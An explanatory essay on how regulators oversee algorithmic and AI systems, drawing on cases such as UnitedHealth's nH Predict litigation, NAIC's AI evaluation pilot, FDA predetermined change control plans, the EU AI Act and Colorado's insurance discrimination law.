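Doctors have the same freedom with drugs. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of American prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. But companies seldom run trials in children or in people with rare diseases, and a doctor limited to approved uses would often have nothing to offer them. That is a good reason not to require FDA approval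 for every use. Hospital committees, state medical boards and malpractice courts can oversee the choice instead, since they can look at the particular patient.

Hospitals also choose thresholds. Suppose a device scores 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, and sounds an alarm for each score above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of ill people for whom the alarm sounds, and specificity is the share of healthy people for whom it stays silent. At one threshold, both are 90%. The device then detects 90 of the ill people and raises 990 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy ones, so about 8% of its alarms are correct.

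The hospital then raises the threshold and changes nothing else. Sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity rises to 95%. The device now finds 80 ill people and gives 495 false alarms, so about 14% of its alarms are correct.

Raising the threshold means ten more missed patients and 495 fewer false alarms. The lower threshold is better only if missing one patient does more harm than about 50 false alarms. That could well be true of a cancer test where a false alarm means one more scan, but it may not be true on a ward where every alarm pulls a nurse away from another patient. The hospital knows how many nurses are on that ward, and a device reviewer in Washington doesn't. This is a reason to leave the threshold to the hospital, but also to have somebody check how the hospital chose it.

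Some manufacturers fix the threshold, which makes it part of the filed artifact, while others let the hospital choose it. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8 for its sepsis score. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the score at the University of Michigan's hospital. At a threshold of 6, it caught 33% of sepsis cases while generating alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced even more alerts. The hospital could adjust this trade-off, but no threshold could make a weak score perform well, so reviewing the threshold does not replace testing the model.

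### nH Predict and the 1% target

A lawsuit over nursing-home care has produced a detailed record of how an organisation's targets can change the effect of a model. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. Its forecasting tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients.

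Ross and Herman (2023), in reports for the health news organisation STAT collected on the Pulitzer Prize page *Finalist*, describe internal documents on how staff had to use nH Predict. In 2022 naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the tool forecast, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. Former case managers said they could be disciplined and possibly dismissed for missing it, even where Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this one.

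The target covered a case manager's patients as a group. If nH Predict forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101. Suppose one of them catches pneumonia and needs five extra days. For the case manager to meet the target, the other nine must leave a total of four days early. Under the 2022 target, they would have had to leave a total of two days early. The forecasts are the same in both years, so an audit of nH Predict's accuracy would not reveal the change in the target.

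UnitedHealth disputes STAT's account. A naviHealth spokesperson told the reporters that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as an aid for planning a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. According to the company, these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

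Parts of both accounts could be true. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. The forecast can therefore affect when a case reaches a physician, and a performance target can affect whether the coordinator sends it there. Both can happen without a physician seeing the forecast. The public record does not show how often either happened, if at all.

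Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm instead.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). These include policies and training materials for nursing-home claims from 2017 onwards, and records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined staff who make recommendations on this care. UnitedHealth must also produce its projected savings from buying naviHealth and its AI Review Board's documents on the nH Predict tool. It does not have to produce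 the tool's data, rules or source code, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant.

That ruling supports the view that the rules around a model matter more than the model itself, although it depended partly on which claims the plaintiffs could still pursue. A claim that the forecasts were inaccurate would have made the data much more important. The court also cited a Senate staff report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase can't be attributed to the tool alone, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

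A newer dispute in the case is whether filing a price with a regulator can protect an insurer from damages over a practice it did not file. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), from September, again denies the allegations and adds a defence under the filed rate doctrine, by which courts generally refuse to award damages that would second-guess a filed rate. The plaintiffs want compensation for having paid too much for their Medicare Advantage plans, and insurers submit bids for such plans to the federal Medicare agency. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) cites an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not bar claims, because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to the agency. If UnitedHealth's defence succeeds, its customers could lose one measure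 of damages for a practice that the agency may never have reviewed.

By September 2026, the court had not decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, and it had not certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set about 6 December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may slip because, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 14 October for their expert disclosures and asked both sides to propose extensions to the other deadlines.

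### What an examiner can ask for

State insurance regulators can get documents like these without a lawsuit, through a market conduct examination. They choose a company, often because complaints or its annual claims data look unusual. They ask for its guidelines, manuals and training material, and check a random sample of its files against the law and the company's own rules. An examiner who pulled the files on the two hardware stores could find the memo about the favoured broker, or credits with no reasons recorded.

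Examinations can also cover how a company sets up a model it has bought. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle a multistate examination of its use of Colossus, a program that many insurers used to value injury claims. An insurer tunes Colossus using examples of its own claims. The regulators objected that Allstate had not tuned it consistently across its regions, and the company agreed to supervise the tuning more closely. The regulators could intervene without having approved Colossus first, but they did so only after Allstate had used it for years.

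Sampling has limits too. The NAIC's handbook for examiners suggests tolerating errors in up to 7% of claims files. If an insurer mishandles 10% of its claims and examiners read 100 files, there is about a one-in-five chance that they will find seven errors or fewer and pass the company. Examiners may also miss problems that don't show up in individual files. A denial that a physician signed and justified under Medicare's criteria would probably look correct, even if the case had reached the physician because of a target.

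In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which about half the states have since issued in some form. It calls for insurers to keep a written programme for their AI systems that covers governance, testing, internal controls and outside vendors, with stricter controls where a system could do consumers more harm. The bulletin also explains that existing laws on unfair trade practices apply to decisions that AI makes or supports, and lists what regulators may ask to see. It does not require insurers to get approval for a model.

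The NAIC has spent much of 2026 testing a questionnaire that turns the bulletin's expectations into requests for evidence. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), regulators changed its name from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, since it is neither a certification nor a rating. The draft has four exhibits. Exhibit A covers how widely the company uses AI, Exhibit B how it governs that use, Exhibit C the details of its high-risk systems, and Exhibit D the data behind them. Regulators also want to see change histories and to know whether the company can audit and explain an individual result.

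The pilot began in March with twelve states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were due to take part and that trade groups had heavily criticized the pilot.

The results so far are mostly about the questionnaire. In the August minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), officials reported that some states had used it in examinations they had already planned, while others had sent it out separately. States could change the questions or add their own, which helps a state investigate a particular company but will make answers harder to compare across states. The working group had collected written comments from insurers and planned two rounds of public comment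 before adopting a final version at the NAIC's fall meeting. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the association was broadening the pilot.

### Regulating how a company manages itself

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the general theory behind rules like the bulletin. It compares three points at which a government can intervene. A government can require a particular technology, such as a filter on a chimney. It can set a performance standard, such as a limit on what comes out of the chimney, and let the factory decide how to meet it. Or it can require the company to plan, which means identifying its own hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and keeping records. Food safety rules often take this last form. A processor works out where contamination could enter its production line, sets limits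 at those points and records whether it stays within them.

Coglianese and Lazer argued that management-based regulation makes most sense when companies differ so much that a single technical rule would suit few of them, and when the regulator can't easily measure the result it cares about. If the regulator could measure that result, a performance standard would be simpler and would leave companies freer. Insurers' use of AI seems to meet the first condition, since one company may use it to summarise medical records and another to price car insurance. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because a state can count denials and delays fairly easily but would find it much harder to tell how many denials were wrong.

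Letting companies plan their own controls is attractive because a company knows its operations better than an official does and can revise its controls without waiting for a new rule. But it may also use this knowledge to write a plan that looks good and costs little. Coglianese and Lazer therefore thought that regulators would still have to check the plans and how companies carried them out.

### Frontier developers as regulated companies

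In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies instead of to particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They leave out systems that perform a specific task, such as processing insurance claims, so their proposal does not cover a tool like nH Predict. But they say impact assessments could perhaps be reasonable where an insurer uses AI to decide on health coverage.

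One argument is that model-based rules cover the wrong models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. If lawmakers based the threshold on dangerous abilities instead, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

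Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that no inspection of a model would find. A developer might protect a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body that was meant to prevent such failures. Two models might each be acceptable alone but dangerous when the company uses them together.

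They compare banks with drug makers to explain why the company is the better target. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually can't become more dangerous because of what its maker does later. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because a widely used system constantly faces new attacks and needs continuous monitoring. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, made a similar point to the NAIC working group. He said a company can keep the same model and still change the risk considerably by giving it better tools or wider permissions, so approving the model may not amount to approving the deployment.

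The comparison with banking works best for a developer that runs its model on its own servers. A model whose weights anyone can download is more like a shipped drug, since the developer can't withdraw it or change the safeguards on copies others hold. Regulating the developer would still cover its decision to release the model, but not the choices of thousands of deployers, most of whom spend far less than $1 billion. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

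But covering every deployer can burden businesses for routine activities. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI that materially affects decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have needed both before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

The paper is mainly about whom to regulate. It mentions some requirements that covered companies might face, without endorsing any. A law based on this plan could require little more than a published policy, or it could let officials inspect safeguards, staff incentives and internal records. Only the stricter version would do much to control discretion.

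### When the paperwork is good and the decisions are bad

The main objection is that a company can have excellent policies and still treat people badly. Imsirovic told the state regulators that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. When he asked insurers how they governed AI, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop. They mostly told him this in conversation, and he had seen little documentation to support it. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such evidence, so this is one analyst's impression. But UnitedHealth also relies on human decision-makers in its defence, and the dispute there is about what those people were under pressure to do.

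A company may also influence which of its systems regulators examine most closely. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, one aim of the 2025 draft questionnaire was to evaluate action on high-risk AI systems, "as defined by the company". An insurer that classed a claims tool as a planning aid might then avoid the most detailed questions about it.

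Even with constant access, a regulator that oversees the right things, a company and its incentives, can miss a problem. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, was under continuous federal supervision while branch staff, pressed to meet sales targets, opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In 2017 an internal review by the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's incentive plan, and had not followed them up properly.

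Evidence from pollution control is more encouraging. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared American factories in states that required pollution-prevention planning with factories elsewhere. Factories subject to the requirement reduced their toxic releases more. Massachusetts required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out, which suggests that planning can be useful even without an order to act on it. Many factories may have found savings they had overlooked. An insurer that studies its denials may instead find that the fairer decision costs more, so the result may not carry over. Bennear could also measure the effect because factories had to report their releases in pounds.

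The objection is therefore strongest against rules that require only policies. Imsirovic suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged an AI system's result, changed it or stopped the process. He also considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never led the company to change anything. For nH Predict, the equivalent evidence would be how often coordinators supported a stay longer than the forecast, how often physicians agreed, and how many denials patients overturned on appeal.

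A regulator who asked naviHealth for its coverage policy in 2023 would presumably have been told that physicians decide each case using Medicare's criteria. To find the 1% target, the regulator would have had to ask for the case managers' performance goals.

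## The case for approving changes in advance

Companies that sell software find faults after release and want to fix them. If a regulator has approved only one version, the company may have to file again and wait before it can release a significant fix. If the regulator oversees only the company's policies, the company can change the model as often as those policies allow, and nobody outside may know how the new version performs. A middle view is that the regulator should approve a model along with a range of later changes and the tests each change must pass. The company can then make those changes without asking again.

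Approving changes in advance appeals most to makers of medical software. Redesigning an implant takes years, but software can be updated quickly, and a model can often improve as its maker collects more data. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) argued that keeping such a model fixed gives up a key feature of machine learning. To allow this flexibility, the regulator has to decide which tests will be good enough for a version that doesn't exist yet.

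### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA proposed this approach for AI devices in April 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, the agency may approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes changes that would normally need a new submission, and once it is approved, the manufacturer may make them without one. The device has to be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it later. A device that came to market through 510(k) clearance must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

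The FDA set out what it wants from makers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued the guidance in August 2025. The FDA Group, which publishes a newsletter about the agency, reported that the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. A plan has three parts.

The maker begins with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change, the reason for it, whether software or a person will make it, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Typical examples are retraining on more data of the same kind, supporting a new brand of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the indications for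 use (the conditions and patients the device is for) would be too hard to judge in advance.

Next comes the modification protocol, which covers four subjects:

- **Data:** how the maker will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the people training the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what prompts the maker to retrain it.
- **Performance:** the measures, pass marks and statistical tests, all chosen beforehand.
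- **Updates:** how the maker will install the new version, inform users and monitor results afterwards.

If a change fails its test, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test the change again only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

The last part is an impact assessment. The maker compares the device with each change to the unchanged device, and weighs the benefits and risks. The maker also has to explain how the changes affect one another and what they would do together.

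The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices. One is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The maker retrains the model, meets both conditions and releases it without a new submission. In another version, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. That may be valuable, but the plan didn't mention it or include a way to test it, so the maker needs a new submission before claiming this ability.

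The maker must follow the plan's method as well as its list of changes. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of ventilator software makes a change that its plan allows, but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct, so it needs a new submission too. A maker that departs from its plan can be selling an illegal device, which the FDA may seize. Revising the plan itself generally takes another submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) also note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, their summary of the reissued guidance.

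Fibresolve, a device the FDA authorised through the De Novo route, has such a plan. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a later update to its diagnostic model. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. The developers also made sure that no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and checked that results for subgroups of patients did not fall below the previous version's by more than an agreed margin.

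Most makers have not done the same. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. Some makers with plans may never use them. Minor changes need no submission even without a plan, so a company that expects few large updates has little reason to write one.

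Regulators are still expanding the idea. FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* proposed offering these plans for devices generally, and the agency put the final version on its priority list for fiscal year 2026. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that an international forum of device regulators had finished a document to help other countries write their own rules.

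### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

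Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation.

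A provider in the EU can avoid reassessments by planning more changes at the start. A device maker in the United States could try the same, but the FDA reads its plan and can refuse it. For most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no outsider has to approve its list of changes. A vague list is still risky, because a national authority could later decide that the provider hadn't really planned a particular change.

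Nobody has much experience with these rules yet. The EU postponed the high-risk requirements in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 43 is in a later section, but an assessment checks the requirements in section 2, so there would be little for a reassessment to check before those dates.

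### How bank supervisors sort changes

EU banking rules sort each change to a bank's models by importance when the bank proposes it, rather than requiring the bank to predict its changes. A large bank may use its own models to estimate how likely its borrowers are to default, and the results help determine how much capital it must hold against losses. A model that makes loans look safer than they are saves the bank money, so supervisors have good reason to watch for changes in that direction.

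The European Banking Authority, which drafts the detailed rules, explains in its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) that a bank needs approval to use an internal ratings-based (IRB) model and again before making a material change to it. For other changes, the bank only has to notify its supervisor, sometimes beforehand and sometimes afterwards. Under the 2014 version of the rules, one test of materiality is whether the change reduces the bank's risk-weighted credit exposures, the total on which its capital requirement depends, by at least 1.5%.

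After ten years with those rules, the EBA set out to reduce the number of changes that need approval. In its March 2026 revision, it kept the automatic requirement for approval for rebuilding a model and re-estimating its risk parameters, and for significant changes to the definition of default. Routine maintenance will generally need only notification unless it exceeds a numerical threshold. The Council of the EU (2026) summarises the aims as shorter approval times, less administrative work and faster improvements to models. In June 2026 the EBA listed the new rules as not yet applicable.

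A bank supervisor hears about every change, so it can see when small ones add up, whereas the FDA leaves a device maker to document permitted changes in its own files. If a bank made ten changes that each reduced its risk-weighted exposures by 1.4%, just under the threshold, the total would fall by about 13%. But the FDA and the maker agree on a test before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder to choose a flattering one. The banking approach also depends on having a single number, required capital, that captures most of what the supervisor cares about, and there is no such number for a chatbot.

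### A plan for changing a system prompt

In an invented example, a plan might cover a pharmacy chain's chatbot that follows a system prompt with rules such as never suggesting more than the dose on the label. The regulator allows the company to rewrite the prompt to update facts, change the tone or clarify an existing rule, but not to remove a rule or give the chatbot a new tool. Before releasing a new prompt, the company must run the chatbot through test conversations and count the answers that break a rule. It must then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of rule-breaking answers, a range meant to allow for luck in the sample, and the upper end must be below 3%.

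Suppose a new prompt leads to 20 breaches in 1,000 tests. The observed rate is 2%, but the upper end of the interval is about 3.1%, so the prompt fails. With 100 breaches in 5,000 tests, the observed rate would still be 2%, but the upper end would be about 2.4% and the prompt would pass. Uncertainty therefore counts against the company, which can reduce it by running more tests.

The plan has to specify the calculation as well as the limit. The figure of 3.1% comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided 95% bound would be about 2.9%, and the same 20 breaches would pass. If the plan left the choice open, a company could wait for the results and then pick the calculation that let it pass.

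The company could also keep trying new prompts until one passed. If it wrote 50 prompts that each truly broke the rules 3% of the time, and ran 1,000 tests on each, about one of them would pass by luck. The plan should therefore require the company to record every failed attempt and, when a prompt passes after several others have failed, to test it again on new conversations. The test conversations also need to resemble real ones, because a thousand rewordings of one question about aspirin would provide much less evidence than conversations with a thousand different customers.

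### Why the original version has to stay the baseline

Drift can build up under a plan with a firm limit, just as it can over a chain of 510(k) comparisons. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's approved prompt led to breaches in 1% of conversations. The company then makes six changes that each raise the true rate by a quarter of a percentage point. It runs 5,000 tests on every version and compares each new version with the previous one.

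A typical result would be 50 breaches for the original and 62 or 63 for the next version. A gap that small could easily be chance, so the company sees no reason to stop. The next five comparisons look much the same. By the sixth change the true rate is 2.5%, and a typical result of 125 breaches still narrowly passes the 3% limit.

Between the original and the sixth version, breaches rose from 50 to 125, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. If the plan allowed a total rise of no more than half a point above the original, the third change would have exceeded the limit. The total rise is the right thing to measure, although the company would need more than 5,000 tests per version to measure such a small rise reliably.

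Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, it happened regularly under simple approval policies that did not control the overall rate of error. Two policies that did control it limited bio-creep without blocking many useful updates. This is encouraging, since a regulator then does not have to choose between freezing a model and letting it decline. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. The distribution changes as hospitals treat different patients and chatbot users learn new ways around the rules.

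The test conversations therefore need updating too. When they change, the company has to run the original version of the chatbot on the new set, because otherwise it can't tell whether the chatbot got worse or the tests got harder. So it has to keep the original weights, prompt, filters and settings working for as long as the plan lasts, including any parts that another company supplies.

Comparing an update with the previous version is still useful. If one update cuts the breach rate from 1% to 0.3% and the next raises it to 0.9%, the newest version is better than the original but has three times the breach rate of the version it replaced. The FDA asks makers to compare a modified device with both the original and the most recent version.

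Congress also protected the baseline by barring makers from using a version changed under a plan as the predicate for a new device. They must use the version the FDA originally cleared. This protection ends if the FDA clears the changed version in a later 510(k) submission, because that version can then serve as a predicate. In that review, the FDA does not plan to re-examine changes the maker made properly under its plan, although it wants a summary of them and of how the device now performs. An undemanding review can therefore still allow the baseline to move.

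Subgroup results also need a fixed baseline. Fibresolve's developers held overall accuracy to the original targets but compared subgroup results with those of the previous version. For the first update, the previous version is the original, but if later updates use the same check, results for a small group of patients could worsen slightly each time while overall accuracy stays on target.

### General-purpose models

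Approving changes in advance works best for a product with a known use. A company that makes software for reading lung scans can list the scanners the software will support and knows what a correct diagnosis looks like. A frontier developer that retrains its model expects improvement at thousands of tasks at once, and may not discover some of the model's new abilities until after release. In the FDA's example of the intensive care monitor, one unplanned ability required a new submission. By that standard, nearly every new version of a general-purpose model would need one.

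The FDA has not settled how to handle such models in medicine either. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for advice on regulating devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the agency's general approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The FDA had suggested judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber observed that these devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. That range suggests it would be hard to write one list of permitted changes for all of them.

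It is also unclear who would write the plan. The FDA Group describes a petition about vision-language models, which work with both images and text. The petitioner wants to know whether a model sold for hospitals to fine-tune on their own data is itself a medical device and, if so, whether it is a component or a finished product. If the hospital makes the final changes, a plan that binds only the developer would not cover them. Nor would it cover a system prompt that a business adds to a developer's model. The developer could test a sample of likely prompts, but not every prompt a business might write.

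A percentage limit works poorly for rare and very serious harms. Breaking a rule about tone in 2% of conversations might be tolerable, but breaking a rule against helping someone make a weapon that often would not be. To show by the pharmacy's method that the rate is below one in 100,000, a company would need about 369,000 tests with no breaches. Those tests would also have to include the tricks a determined attacker would try, some of which don't exist yet.

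Still, a plan could cover part of a frontier system. The developer can describe certain prompt edits in advance and test a filter at both ends of its permitted range. New weights, new tools and wider permissions would go back to the regulator for review. As in banking, the developer could also report each permitted change so that someone outside the company can assess their combined effect.

The plan could still be too slow, because a developer may need to change a prompt within hours to stop an attack. It could let the developer immediately release changes that only restrict the system and test them afterwards. But restrictions can do harm too. If the pharmacy's chatbot stopped answering any question that mentioned an overdose, it would break fewer rules about doses but also turn away a parent whose child had just swallowed a bottle of pills. The plan would therefore need a second test to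 check that the chatbot still answers the questions it should.

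## The case for judging the whole system by its results

Supporters of judging results would let a company choose whatever model, thresholds and staff it likes, and have the regulator measure how people fare under the combination. They argue that accurate software and sensible hospital rules don't help a woman if her cancer is still missed. Similarly, a pharmacy that tests its chatbot on invented conversations learns what the chatbot would answer, but not whether real customers take the right dose.

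The regulator can then spot a problem before knowing which step caused it. Comparing the two hardware stores' final insurance prices reveals the gap between them, whether it came from an underwriter's judgment or a head-office memo.

### A trial of software, rule and radiologists

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also helped the radiologists find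 suspicious areas, but they decided whom to call back.

The trial therefore tested the software, the rule for assigning readers and the radiologists' judgment together. Because the women were randomly assigned to groups, the researchers could attribute a large enough difference in results to the new arrangement.

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44.2%. False alarms did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the final results, specificity was 98.5% in both.

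Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to do harm. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it, or about 82 cases against 93. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, which gives it a sensitivity (the share of all these cancers caught at screening) of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% without AI.

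The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than under double reading. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate under double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the new arrangement passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

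The result is also specific to this combination. In another trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the ratio of detection rates was 1.04. In a Korean study, where a single radiologist normally reads each examination, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across the three studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. A hospital that bought the software used in the Swedish trial but gave every examination to one reader, or changed the risk threshold, would be running a system that the trial did not test.

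### Colorado's law on insurance outcomes

Colorado tried to apply the same idea to insurance. The state's *Senate Bill 21-169*, which became law in July 2021, prohibits unfair discrimination based on race, sex, disability and several other characteristics in marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims handling. It mainly targets external consumer data, such as credit scores and shopping habits, and the models that use them.

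The definition of unfair discrimination depends on the outcome, so an insurer could break the law without intending to. Using the data or model is unfair if the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic and its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, beyond what differences in losses and costs reasonably explain. The act exempts most commercial insurance but covers business owners' policies costing $10,000 a year or less, which could include the hardware stores' policies.

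The detailed rules are narrower. Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to individual life insurance and, since October 2025, to private car insurance and health benefit plans, and it addresses only race. Insurers must have their boards oversee the use of external data, keep a version-controlled inventory of data and models, and explain material changes to that inventory. Every year an officer must attest that the company complies, or the company must submit a plan to correct the problem. In health insurance, a medical provider must be ultimately responsible when a model informs a decision to deny or modify a request for care.

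Most of this regulates how a company manages itself. Insurers must also describe the statistical tests that the Division requires, but the Division has not adopted any. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (October 2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from this part of their 2024 and 2025 reports and told them to expect it in later reports. In June 2026 the Division extended the waiver to all three kinds of insurance until it adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, so five years after the act Colorado still had no official way to measure the outcomes that the law covers.

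An earlier proposal, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, shows how a test could work for life insurance. Insurers rarely record race, so they would have estimated it from applicants' names and addresses. They would then have compared approval rates by race, and could have adjusted for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of policy. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would have led to a second stage. A gap between 90% approval for white applicants and 84% for otherwise similar Black applicants, for example, would have been large enough. A separate test would have looked for premiums at least 5% above the average.

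In the second stage, the insurer would have run a regression, a statistical model of its decisions, once without estimated race and once with it. If the coefficient on any external variable differed between the two runs, the draft would have deemed that variable, and any model using it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer would then have had to immediately take reasonable steps to fix the outcome and test whether those steps had worked.

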